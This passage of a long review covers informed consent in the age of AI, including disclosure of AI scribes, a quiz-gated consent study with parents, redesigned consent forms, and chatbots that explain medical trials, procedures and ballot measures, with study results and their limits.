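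These demands conflict, because each extra disclosure makes it harder to keep the form short. Four experts, three in medicine and one in law, reviewed the checklist and gave its readability requirements the lowest average score, 3.7 out of 5. Only one item requires testing comprehension, and it concerns a visual aid. A form could therefore meet almost the whole checklist without anyone checking whether participants understood it.

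### When doctors must disclose AI

Lawyers have debated what to tell patients about AI at least since *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) gave the question its first in-depth legal treatment. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, proposes that doctors disclose AI once it is more than a background tool and plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment. US courts already treat surgeon substitutions and outsourced scan readings as relevant to patients. Rodriguez argues that a reasonable patient would also want to know that software had helped to rule out cancer.

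The proposed rule doesn't require a technical explanation, a veto or a human-only alternative. That makes it easier to comply with but gives patients notice without the power to refuse. It is also unclear whether the rule covers AI scribes. A scribe that only writes down what people say looks like a background tool, but one NYU physician complained that the software had given a patient a diagnosis the physician disagreed with.

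*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Physicians feared that mandatory disclosure of AI use would overwhelm patients, and one expected to spend most of each visit explaining AI tools. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. Patient advocates and ethicists generally wanted patients to know, and one advocate called for informed consent in plain language.

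The suture comparison works better for a risk calculator than for a scribe, because a scribe sends a private conversation to a company. The worry about time is more convincing, but it is mainly an objection to explaining everything during the visit. At UC Davis, 43% of patients wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment. Lawrence and colleagues likewise suggest giving information beforehand and confirming consent in the exam room. An assistant could answer patients' questions in between without taking the doctor's time.

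European law goes further in some respects. Italy's Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever a patient's care involves AI, according to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. The relevant part of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This clearly covers a hospital chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers an AI scribe, because the patient is talking to the doctor while the software records.

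Santangelo and colleagues propose disclosing more about an AI the more it matters to the decision, so patients wouldn't have to sign separately for a minor background algorithm. They also want doctors to respect a patient's refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustifiably delaying care or making it worse.

California law also requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. TechTarget reports that patients have sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare for allegedly using an AI scribe without consent. A similar lawsuit accuses Sharp HealthCare of secretly recording visits and falsely stating in patients' medical records that they had agreed (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

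### What refusal costs

Interior Health's handout and a sample consent script from the University of Calgary both assure patients that declining an AI scribe will not affect their care. Digital Rights Watch's *Regulators must step in to protect patients from AI Scribes* (2026) objects to a Melbourne clinic that instead refuses to treat patients who don't consent.

Kobi Leins, another patient in Australia, had reviewed a transcription platform's privacy and security for her work before a specialist's practice wanted to use it at her appointment. She declined. The practice told her to accept the AI or find another practitioner, and the appointment was cancelled, according to Information Age's *Kobi refused a doctor's AI. She was told to go elsewhere*. Leins understood the system far better than most patients will, and an assistant could have done little to improve her position. Outside emergencies,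 Australian providers may turn patients away if they help those patients continue their care.

This might mean another phone call and a short wait for someone with several doctors nearby, but it could mean months without treatment for someone who needs the only specialist in the region. The specialist may have a fair reason for insisting on a scribe, since the practice cited a heavy workload and limited time. But if that doctor used to see patients without one, the new condition removes an option patients once had.

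Patients who can't refuse the recording can still withhold information. In the NYU survey, 35% were likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was recording, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept a scribe for routine visits and decline it for sensitive ones. Doctors would still need to be able to take notes themselves, but Leins's specialist claimed to be unable to do timely assessments without AI.

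## Parents quizzed on a privacy policy before they could agree

Nobody at NYU tested what patients had understood before accepting their consent to an AI scribe. A deployer could instead give people a short quiz and accept consent only from those who pass. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, with 293 American parents and the privacy policy of a children's learning app. The policy doesn't mention AI, but it puts parents in the familiar position of having to agree to a long text to get something they want.

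US law requires a parent's consent before a website collects personal information from a child under 13. The parents in the study had children aged three to eight. They imagined that their child wanted to use an app called KidsZone and went through its policy on collecting, sharing and deleting data. They then had to answer six multiple-choice questions without looking back at the policy. The researchers set the pass mark at 80%, so parents needed five right answers. Afterward, the parents decided whether to consent, tried the app for at least two minutes and filled in a survey.

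### Six ways to present one policy

The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of six designs. Every parent received the full text and had to scroll to the end. Most designs highlighted the statements that contained the quiz answers, and two of those also had plain-language explanations beside the highlights. Some designs split the policy into six pages and kept each page on screen for at least five seconds. Another left the policy as plain text but followed it with seven illustrated slides that explained the key terms, again with a five-second minimum.

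In three of the designs, parents who failed the quiz learned which answers were wrong but not what the right ones were. They went through the material again and retook the same quiz. If they failed a second time, they could not consent.

| Design | Passed first time | Passed in the end | Median time on policy | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | no retake | 10 seconds | 17% |
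| Highlights | 19% | no retake | 8 seconds | 19% |
| Highlights, timed pages | 31% | no retake | 55 seconds | 24% |
| Highlights, explanations | 21% | 35% | 39 seconds | 41% |
| Highlights, explanations, timed pages | 15% | 44% | 51 seconds | 44% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 42% | 54% | 70 seconds | 31% |

Parents who saw the slides had the highest pass rate on the first attempt, at 41.7%. Pass rates varied across the six designs by more than chance would easily explain, but no design was significantly better than plain text after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Average scores varied less, from 52% to 63%. Parents in the slides group saw the key terms twice before the quiz, so repetition may have helped them more than the format did.

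The policy is more than 1,100 words long and would take an average adult four to five minutes to read. The median parent shown the plain text spent ten seconds on it. Parents in that group still got about half the questions right, compared with the quarter or so expected from guessing. Common sense probably explains the difference. For example, the wrong answers to a question about how parents could get their child's data deleted included clearing the browser history.

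### What the retakes taught

Of the 113 parents who retook the quiz, 75 (66.4%) improved their score, but only 29 passed. That left 84 of the 151 parents in the three designs with retakes unable to consent.

Some of the improvement may have come from eliminating wrong answers. Most questions had four options, so a parent who knew her first answer was wrong could guess among the other three and be right a third of the time. Parents corrected between 45% and 52% of their wrong answers, depending on the design. They probably learned something, but less than the share who improved suggests.

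The hardest question was about how KidsZone resolves disputes. Under the policy, an arbitrator rather than a court decides them, and the decision is final. Only 32% of parents answered correctly on the first attempt. Among those who got it wrong and retook the quiz, 31.5% corrected it, about what guessing among the remaining options would produce. Parents could pass the quiz without getting this question right, even though arbitration may be the term that matters most if something goes wrong.

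### Agreement with and without understanding

In the three designs without retakes, parents could consent whatever their score. Of these parents, 31 of the 32 who passed the quiz (96.9%) and 107 of the 110 who failed (97.3%) agreed to the policy, so a company could not have told from agreement alone which parents had understood the terms.

Understanding may still affect what people decide. Parents in these three designs saw the correct answers after the quiz and before they chose. Those who failed may have read the corrections and found nothing to object to, or they may have ignored them.

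A bigger problem is that everyone saw the same policy. KidsZone promises to ask parents before it collects a child's precise location, and to delete a child's data on request. Perhaps nearly every parent would accept these terms after studying them for an hour. R also requires an acceptance rate for an unacceptable policy, which this study couldn't measure. Suppose a second version let KidsZone sell children's locations to advertisers, which parents generally found unacceptable. If 40% of those who passed the quiz still agreed, their R would be 97/40, or about 2.4. If 97% of those who failed agreed, their R would be 1. Understanding would then matter a great deal, but the published results would be the same.

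The choice was also hypothetical, because the researchers collected no data from the children. They paid parents to give feedback on an app, so agreeing may have felt like part of the job. Of the 1,207 people who started the study, 914 didn't finish it. Most left near the beginning, but any parents who quit because they disliked the quiz or the policy are missing from the results.

### Making the company prove that people understood

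The experiment grew out of a legal proposal called demonstrably informed consent. Frischmann and Vardi (2025) argue in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* that contract and privacy law should adopt it in place of ordinary assent and informed consent. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) develop it into a legal standard that would require whoever drafts the terms to produce reliable evidence that a person understood the ones that matter. Both also worked on the KidsZone study.

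This adds a burden of proof to the strict view that consent requires understanding. The GDPR already makes companies prove that people consented but, as Ma and colleagues point out, it doesn't clearly require proof that they understood the specific terms.

Nancy Kim, who reviewed the earlier article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, says the change would give firms a duty to teach. She considers a consumer's duty to read unfair when firms design terms that nobody can read. She also notes that the change would make it more expensive for firms to add terms just because they can. Frischmann and Rajtmajer think companies can afford it, since many already put their own staff through online ethics courses that work similarly.

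Under such a rule, the employer in Chicago could not rely on the applicant's click. It would need evidence that she knew, for example, that software would score her answers and how often the software is wrong. If the employer didn't know the error rate, it couldn't tell her.

*The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law* (Bougiakiotis, 2026) disputes the assumption that turning laypeople into ideal decision-makers would best protect privacy. It argues that a decision to share data doesn't mainly concern the person who shares it. An applicant who lets a software company keep her video may help it build a product that scores people who never agreed to anything, even if she got full marks on a quiz about the privacy policy.

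### Who fails, and what a pass is worth

A quiz may exclude the people it is meant to protect. In the KidsZone study, 32.1% of parents with a graduate degree passed on the first attempt, compared with 11.8% of those with no more than a high-school education. The groups are small, but the direction of the difference isn't surprising.

How much this matters depends on what happens to people who fail. A child who can't use one learning app hasn't lost much. But if the Chicago employer considers only applicants who consent, a woman who fails the quiz loses her chance at the job because of a rule meant to help her. If a clinic treated a failed quiz as refusing the AI scribe, the doctor would take notes by hand and the patient would still get the appointment.

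Medical researchers have responded in several ways when people fail these tests. The *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study*, a US survey, ended 181 interviews because people failed either a simple knowledge check or a cognitive test. It treated repeated failure on the knowledge check as a sign that a person lacked the ability to consent. The Personal Genome Project, which publishes volunteers' genetic data, instead lets people take its entrance exam as often as they like. *Toward an open access genomics database of South Africans* says that most researchers don't specify whether to exclude people who fail or keep explaining until they pass, and describes the project's policy as one answer.

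Some evidence suggests that explaining works. In *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, women could agree to an HIV test only after answering six of eight questions adequately, and a counsellor could clear up remaining misunderstandings before they signed. In a stricter malaria study in Nairobi, described in *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study*, volunteers had to answer every question correctly within three attempts, and could ask an investigator for clarification after each attempt. All 146 needed at least two attempts, and 55% needed three. But the study had targeted an educated audience at medical schools, and every volunteer had a physician to talk to. A company with a million customers can't offer each of them that kind of help unless an AI assistant can provide it.

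The other common objection is that people learn only the answers to the quiz. The KidsZone designs are open to this objection because the highlights marked the statements parents needed to pass, and the retake repeated the same questions. Passing shows that a parent could recall a few facts a minute or two later.

UK rules require firms to check that customers understand the risks before selling them cryptocurrency, and companies write the questions themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed a sample of these checks in *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024). Some tests included clearly implausible wrong answers. In others, "all of the above" was correct whenever it appeared, or the right answer was always much longer than the rest. Some firms gave customers points for saying they knew a lot. A few reused questions on retakes,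 although the rules require new ones and, after two failures in a row, a wait of at least 24 hours.

A firm loses a sale when a customer fails its test, so it has a reason to make the test easy. A deployer that quizzes people about its own AI system has the same reason, and it may also decide which facts count as important. The FCA's examples of good practice include key questions that customers must get right to pass, which would have caught the parents who missed the arbitration clause. The regulator has since strengthened its guidance on these tests and will consult on further changes, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Final rules for new UK crypto regime*.

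Better questions would also ask people to apply what they had read, as the Austrian researchers did with the case of Harald G. For example, a parent could be asked what KidsZone should do if a child types her full name into a story. The parent would have to work out that KidsZone should either delete the name or email the parent for permission, rather than just match a phrase to a highlighted sentence. Even then, a deployer would learn more from a fail than from a pass. Someone who can't answer basic questions about a system probably doesn't understand it, but it's possible to pass having learned little beyond the answers.

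### Shorter forms and videos

If so many people fail, the documents may be at fault. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared a 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke drug with two simpler versions, one 14 pages long and the other three. Both simpler versions used tables, timelines, and shorter words and sentences, and a reader with less than a sixth-grade education should be able to follow them. The 334 participants, all American adults, each received one of the three forms at random. They imagined being a patient invited to join the trial, then answered 14 questions from memory.

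Readers of the 14-page form got 79.3% of the answers right, compared with 65.7% for the original and 69.3% for the three-page version. The gap between the original and the three-page version could easily be due to chance. Plain language helped, but cutting most of the content seems to have cancelled the benefit. The same may happen when people ask an AI assistant to condense a long document to a page.

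The differences were larger on some important points. Only 31% of people who read the original could name the drug's most common risk, compared with 68% of those who read the 14-page form. Yet 93% of the first group and 96% of the second felt well informed. The 14-page form didn't significantly change how willing people were to join. It also didn't improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants in particular, so a simpler document may not help the people a quiz is most likely to exclude very much.

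*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) tested videos on 1,535 people at Duke University who were deciding whether to join a real study of obesity and heart disease. All of them received an 11-page text. Three-quarters also received a video of about 13 minutes, which was either animated or presented by a physician or an actor playing a patient.

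The videos made no clear difference to consent rates or quiz scores. Consent ranged from 53.0% with the patient video to 62.4% with the physician video, and was 58.2% with text alone. Among those who consented, 87.3% of the text-only group got at least five of seven questions right, compared with 83.9% to 87.2% of the video groups.

These scores can't be fairly compared with the much lower ones of the KidsZone parents. The Duke quiz covered matters such as the right to withdraw, which are much the same in any study. Only people who had already agreed took it, so nobody knows what the other 42% understood. If a video helped some people see why they should refuse, this trial would not have shown it.

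The videos gave viewers no way to respond. Gouda and colleagues mention an older trial in which people were deciding whether to give samples to a biobank, and some of them also worked through 13 interactive questions. Those people understood more, whether the questions came from a person or a screen, which is more encouraging for chatbots than anything in the Duke results.

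## Chatbots that explain medical procedures and trials to patients

A chatbot lets patients ask questions as well as answer them. The earliest consent chatbots followed fixed rules. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* describes one from before ChatGPT, which led patients through the consent process and offered more information on request. Users liked setting their own pace, but the chatbot could only tell them what its developers had prepared. A chatbot built on a large language model can answer questions nobody anticipated, though its answers can be false.

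### How a consent chatbot answers

Developers can limit that risk by having the chatbot answer from a document that experts have approved, such as a trial's consent form. Software finds the passages that most closely match the patient's question, and the language model writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A cautious design would also check the finished answer against the document, and refer the patient to a clinician when the document doesn't cover the question. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) recommends such referrals and warns that retrieval alone doesn't guarantee safety.

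In *RESPECT* (2026), Giorgi, Ryan and Kim describe a chatbot they built at Stanford University for a low-risk study of cognitive training. It draws on 36 questions and answers that the team wrote from the study's consent form. When a participant asks a question, such as whether she will get to see her brain scan, a filter trained on those 36 questions and 50 unanswerable ones first predicts whether the form can answer it. If the question passes, the software finds the three most similar stored questions and gives their answers to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which writes the reply. Nothing checks this reply against the form before the participant reads it. If the question fails, the chatbot apologizes and suggests contacting the study team.

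The team tested accuracy in two ways. First, they removed each stored question in turn and asked the chatbot that question. Another language model scored how closely the reply matched the reference answer, from 0 to 1. RESPECT averaged 0.49, while GPT-4o mini, given the whole consent form, averaged 0.94. This was a hard test for RESPECT because the team had removed the best source for each answer. In the second test, the team kept the stored questions and asked reworded versions with misspellings and slang. RESPECT averaged 0.71, and GPT-4o mini, again given the whole form, averaged 0.90. Retrieval didn't improve accuracy here, though it may be useful with hundreds of pages of documents.

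The safety test used 36 questions that the chatbot should answer and 100 that it should refuse because they were ambiguous, misleading, ethically inappropriate or not covered by the form.

| System | Refused, of 100 it should refuse | Answered, of 36 it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 97 | 25 |
| RESPECT without the filter | 94 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini with the whole form | 90 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini with three random stored answers | 100 | 11 |

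The filter stopped three more bad questions but also blocked six good ones. Giorgi and colleagues vary how strict it is and plot the share of good questions answered against the share of bad ones refused at each setting. The area under this curve is 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They suggest favouring useful answers in a low-risk study like theirs and caution in a dangerous one.

RESPECT is meant to treat any question about the decision itself as ethically inappropriate, and so to refuse if a participant asks whether she should join. This leaves her to weigh the choice herself, but she may also get no help if she asks which burdens matter most for someone who lives alone.

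Finally, five members of the research team who hadn't built the system rated its answers. Average accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 depending on the topic, and satisfaction from 3.8 to 4.5. A reviewer noticed that the chatbot avoided giving exact payment figures even when asked. No prospective participants used the chatbot, so these results don't show how well they would have understood its answers. Giorgi and colleagues cite a study in which language models did well on medical tasks on their own but didn't improve the decisions of members of the public who used them.

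### What patients learned and how they felt

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies found in a February 2025 search. Only five used AI in the consent process itself. The rest examined documents or answers that a model had written. Most of the models were versions of ChatGPT that are now several generations old, so the results show what earlier chatbots could do.

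*Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography* (Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant trial, which is also one of the oldest. Aydin and colleagues randomly assigned patients awaiting their first angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, to conventional consent or to a chatbot that they call ChatGPT-3. Patients who used the chatbot did significantly better on a questionnaire about the risks, but the two groups were about equally satisfied, so measuring satisfaction alone would not have revealed the benefit. The trial didn't measure whether better understanding led to better decisions.

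Chung, Sidhom and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice*, gave nine men access to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in addition to an ordinary consultation. Nine others had only the consultation. Clinicians rated the men's understanding at 8.8 out of 10 with ChatGPT and 6.7 without it, and consultations were about three minutes shorter in the ChatGPT group. However, the study did not test the men's understanding, and knowing who had used ChatGPT, which is hard to hide from clinicians in a trial like this, may have influenced their ratings.

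In *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), staff used ChatGPT to help explain knee replacements to patients. According to Dababneh and colleagues, these patients were less anxious after giving consent than patients who had the usual explanation, and more satisfied with their preoperative education. An anxiety score doesn't show whether patients were less afraid of unlikely complications, which would be welcome, or had heard less about the likely ones, which would be worrying.

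In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent*, Teasdale, Mills and Costello (2024) asked 86 people to imagine that they were about to have their tonsils out and to spend 15 to 20 minutes questioning GPT-4. Afterwards, 71% felt adequately informed, 86% found the information clear and 42% felt reassured about the security of their data. The study relied entirely on participants' own impressions, with no comprehension test or comparison group. Some participants were nurses and surgical staff, who presumably already knew a fair amount about the subject.

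How people feel about an explanation also depends on who they think gave it. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, participants read a conversation about gallbladder surgery that GPT-4 had generated. Some believed the patient was talking to a surgeon or a junior doctor, and others to an AI. Koliou and colleagues report that 87.6% considered the AI version valid consent but only 59.5% were satisfied with it, compared with more than 93% when the same words were attributed to a human. The stories also differed in that the doctors had ten minutes in person, while the AI was available online for two weeks. Even so, much of the gap can't be due to the quality of the explanation.

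There is much less evidence on the quality of decisions. Dababneh and colleagues include a 2021 American trial that compared how an AI decision aid and educational material affected decision quality in people with knee arthritis, but the trial predates ChatGPT and their summary of the results leaves it out. The best evidence comes from conventional decision aids. Koliou and colleagues cite a review of 58 trials with 14,981 candidates for elective surgery, in which such aids improved both knowledge and decision quality. A hospital choosing a tool today should compare a chatbot with one of these aids, because a hurried conversation is much easier to improve on.

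### Simpler text and weaker warnings

Many more studies have used language models to rewrite consent documents. Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, had GPT-4 write forms for five procedures, including a heart bypass. The forms averaged 414 words, took about two minutes to read and were at roughly a sixth-grade reading level. All five got perfect scores on a published checklist, but three of the study's own authors did the scoring.

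In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite liver surgery consent forms from seven South Korean institutions so that a seventh-grader could follow them, while keeping all essential information. The forms became about 30% shorter, and the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%. But liver surgeons who didn't know which version they were reading gave the descriptions of risk a lower average score in the rewritten forms (1.9) than in the originals (2.3). The difference was just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison, but was significant after the researchers accounted for differences between hospitals and raters.

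The model mostly kept the list of complications but often cut details of their severity, consequences and treatment. A patient could read that liver failure is possible without learning how bad it would be. Specialists may overvalue detail that patients can't use. Patients would still be better off if they understood twice as much of a slightly less detailed description, but Oh and colleagues didn't test patients, so nobody knows whether they did.

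Models don't always simplify, either. Brock, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Consent Aid for Carpal Tunnel Release*, found that ChatGPT's information about a hand operation scored higher for quality than a standard leaflet but required a twelfth-grade reading level, while the leaflet required a level between seventh and eighth grade. The table in Dababneh and colleagues' review swaps these grades, so the result wrongly appears as one of the review's larger improvements. The review also describes a study in which 94% of patients found GPT-4's answers about prostate radiotherapy easy to understand, although the answers scored 24 on a 100-point readability scale where health material for the public should reach 60. Either the scale is a poor guide to what patients can follow, or the patients felt that they understood more than they did.

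In the most careful recent comparison, researchers at a hospital in Split, Croatia, randomly gave 133 patients with non-metastatic breast cancer either ChatGPT-4o summaries or the original plain-language summaries of the same two medical reviews. One review was about exercise during treatment and the other about psychological support. Overall, the groups didn't differ significantly in how well they understood the text, how clear and trustworthy they found it, whether they intended to follow its advice, or how confident they felt about deciding. However, the AI summary on psychological support made readers more confident than the original did. The trial, which ended in February 2026, didn't assess whether patients made good decisions.

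The Croatian result is compatible with the angiography trial's because the two studies made different comparisons. The Croatian patients couldn't ask the model questions, and they compared its text with summaries that experts had already written for laypeople. Patients in the angiography trial could ask questions, and the alternative was what a busy doctor had time to explain. AI may help mainly where the existing explanation is poor, or the advantage may come from being able to ask questions. A trial that gave both groups the same good leaflet but only one group a chatbot would help to distinguish these possibilities.

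In the stroke-trial study from the previous section, Emanuel and colleagues found that readers of the three-page form wanted to know more about the study's procedures more often than readers of the longer one. A chatbot attached to the short form might solve this by explaining the procedures on request. Emanuel and colleagues also warn that when researchers add a short summary to a full consent form, participants routinely ignore the form. People given a chatbot may ignore the form too, and they would then depend on the chatbot to bring up anything they hadn't thought to ask about.

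### Deciding with help

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) argues that a patient who relies on a chatbot can still be deciding for herself, because people normally draw on several sources when they make decisions. People buying a house talk to the estate agent, but they also look at websites, talk to relatives who have bought homes and pay a lawyer, and the decision is still theirs.

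The argument builds on earlier work by Wilkinson and Levy, who call such support "scaffolding". People depend on what others know and on tools such as maps and calculators, both to learn the facts and to work out what their own values imply. A patient may care about independence without knowing whether that favours an operation with a long recovery. Wilkinson and Levy claim that such help is part of what makes a decision autonomous. If so, a well-designed chatbot, as another form of scaffolding, could make a patient's decision more her own.

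Even someone who thinks of autonomy as acting on desires one endorses on reflection can agree that it helps to understand a risk, without accepting the whole theory. Allen and colleagues add that patients often hold back questions because they don't want to waste the doctor's time, which they don't have to worry about with a chatbot. Patients might also find it easier to refuse treatment without a doctor in front of them.

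Under one proposal, the doctor first discusses the patient's goals and introduces the chatbot. The patient then uses it at home for as long as she likes, and the chatbot writes a report on what she asked and what she seemed not to understand. The doctor reads the report, talks to her about the gaps in her understanding and only then obtains her consent.

This proposal is more ambitious than RESPECT because it would help patients clarify their values. Allen and colleagues recognise the danger that a chatbot asking a patient how many months of life she would trade for better health may push her towards an answer before she has formed one. They suggest that it show her several ways to weigh the options and ask for her own reasons. Comparing the choices of people with and without the chatbot wouldn't reveal whether it was steering them, since good help should change some decisions too. A better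 test would use a safer and a riskier version of the same procedure and measure how much patients' choices respond to the difference. None of the consent trials described here did this.

The theory also rests on the finding that people rate their own understanding of something higher when they believe that experts understand it and that they have access to those experts. Allen and colleagues take this to show how naturally people share the work of understanding. But it could equally explain why so many patients feel informed after talking to a chatbot, regardless of how much they have learned.

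### Errors the patient can't detect

Relying on a source is reasonable if someone is likely to notice when it goes wrong. Allen and colleagues compare trust in technology with trust in memory. People don't verify every memory, but they notice when one seems hazy, and experienced users develop a similar sense of when to check a machine.

This comparison is weakest for the patients who need the most help. People can tell when their own memory is vague, but a chatbot can state a false complication rate as fluently as a true one, and a patient facing her first angiography has no figure of her own to check it against. In one study reviewed by Dababneh and colleagues, GPT-4 made up ten of the 27 references it gave about knee replacement. A determined patient can catch that mistake by looking for the articles, but she is much less likely to notice a risk that the answer leaves out.

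Another study in the review asked ChatGPT 139 questions about spinal surgery, and 1.3% of its answers contained serious medical errors. If each answer carries that risk independently, a patient who asks ten questions has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.013)^{10} \approx 0.12$$

of receiving at least one. Newer models should do better. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would still be about 1%, or 100 patients for every 10,000 who used the chatbot. Tying it to an approved document should help, and *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study of cancer-trial summaries in which GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the source text. In the same study, over 80% of participants said that they understood the trials better.

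Allen and colleagues would have experts validate the chatbot's content regularly and a doctor review a report of each conversation. This makes someone able to catch mistakes responsible for doing so, instead of the patient, which is the right approach if the doctor has the time. But doctors who can't properly check an AI scribe's notes may not read these reports carefully either. And since the same model would write both the answers and the report, the report could easily leave out a mistake the model made in its answers.

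Human clinicians are fallible too. Teasdale and colleagues note that British hospitals often leave consent to junior doctors, many of whom don't know enough about the procedure. Drug companies' gifts can affect what physicians prescribe. A hospital can search thousands of chatbot transcripts for a recurring mistake and correct it everywhere, which it can't do with doctors' private conversations with patients. It would still have to contact the patients who had already relied on the mistake. On Dougherty's account, an error undermines consent if the patient would have refused had she known the truth, so a wrong figure for a serious risk matters far more than a wrong visiting time.

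### From a known procedure to a changing AI system

Angiography suits a consent chatbot because doctors have performed it for decades and recorded what goes wrong. The chatbot can draw on a reliable document, and hospital staff can spot a false answer. A chatbot explaining an AI system may have no such document and no staff able to check its answers. More than half of the AI trials described earlier had consent forms that didn't disclose the type of AI or its use.

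The known risks of AI systems also carry over less reliably from one hospital to another. Koliou and colleagues point out that predictive models may perform worse in a new hospital because the patients and the way doctors work are different. An error rate measured at one hospital may therefore be wrong for a person deciding whether to accept the system at another. The risks of surgery vary between hospitals too, but the surgeon usually has some experience of the patients there.

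An AI system can change after a patient agrees to its use, whereas an angiography agreed to on Monday will be much the same procedure on Thursday. Suppose a clinic tells patients that its AI scribe deletes recordings after 14 days, and an update later extends this to a year. Someone who agreed to the first version hasn't agreed to the second, even if she fully understood what she was told. Koliou and colleagues recommend recording the version of a language model and testing it again after important updates. They have the explaining chatbot in mind, but the system it explains needs the same checks, and patients would need to hear about any change that might alter their decision.

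People also know more about what to ask before a medical procedure than before an AI deployment. Most patients can think to ask whether surgery will hurt and how soon they can go home, but nobody in the Austrian study asked without prompting how reliable the predictions were.

The job applicant in Chicago could ask a chatbot built like RESPECT how often the interview software rejects good candidates. If the employer's document gave no figure, the chatbot should reply that it doesn't have the answer and refer her to the employer, which may have reasons to keep the answer vague. That reply would be useful if it told her that the employer had never disclosed an error rate. But RESPECT's filter gives the same apology when it wrongly blocks a question the document could answer, so she couldn't tell whether the figure was missing.

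## A chatbot for voters deciding on ballot measures

Unlike the job applicant in Chicago, Californians voting on ballot measures get an official guide that explains each measure and prints the arguments on both sides. The November 2024 guide was 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each proposition. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) tests whether a chatbot that answers only from this guide helps voters more than the guide itself.

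The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters online and asked each to consider one of three propositions, none of which was about AI. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let local governments extend rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the voters, chosen at random, got a web version of the guide, and the other half got BallotBot. Like the RESPECT chatbot at Stanford, BallotBot retrieves approved text and uses GPT-4o mini to write an answer from it.

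In the first of three surveys, in October 2024, participants wrote down one to three questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. They then took a five-question multiple-choice quiz, with the guide or chatbot open beside it, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two of the quiz questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide's text on the proposition. The other three were in-depth, with answers later in the text. The second survey was about a week later, and the third was after the election.

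### Finding answers in the guide

In the table, the chatbot figures are the guide group's averages plus the estimated effect of having the chatbot.

| | Guide | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
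| Time spent on participants' own questions | 25 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Correct answers a week later, without the tool | 66% | 66% |

On the in-depth questions, accuracy was 18% higher with the chatbot, and the error rate fell from 24% to 11%. The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on the basic questions, which people could answer by reading the first page.

Some of this improvement came from users having the chatbot answer the quiz questions for them. They sent it about 6,800 messages, and roughly 2,400 of those included a pasted quiz question, or about three per person in a five-question quiz. Looking up a fact is a good use of a chatbot, but someone who pastes in a question and copies the answer may not have understood either.

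Chatbot users gave confident wrong answers to the in-depth questions about half as often as other participants. Ash and colleagues conclude that the chatbot made people better judges of their own performance. But wrong answers themselves fell by almost the same proportion, so chatbot users may have had fewer mistakes to be confident about. Comparing how confident each group was when it was wrong would show whether the chatbot also made people better at noticing a mistake.

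The chatbot helped less with participants' own questions. People who had it spent 80% longer on these questions but were no more likely to say they had found an answer. About 73% of the guide group said they had, and the chatbot raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. These questions matter more for consent than the quiz does because they reflect what each person wants to know before deciding. The guide may not have contained the missing answers, in which case no chatbot confined to it could have supplied them.

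The chatbot did seem to make some people more willing to look things up. At the end of the first survey, 12% of chatbot users clicked to see information on another proposition, compared with 7% of the guide group. Ash and colleagues also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question. Among people who had known little about their proposition, chatbot users asked for about six cents less than the 47 cents the guide group wanted, but only if they had seen their quiz scores. People may need evidence that a tool is helping them before they find it worth the effort.

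### After a week without the tool

The 1,169 people who returned for the second survey answered three questions from memory, and the two groups did equally well. The experiment can't show how much either group had learned, because everyone in it had used one source or the other.

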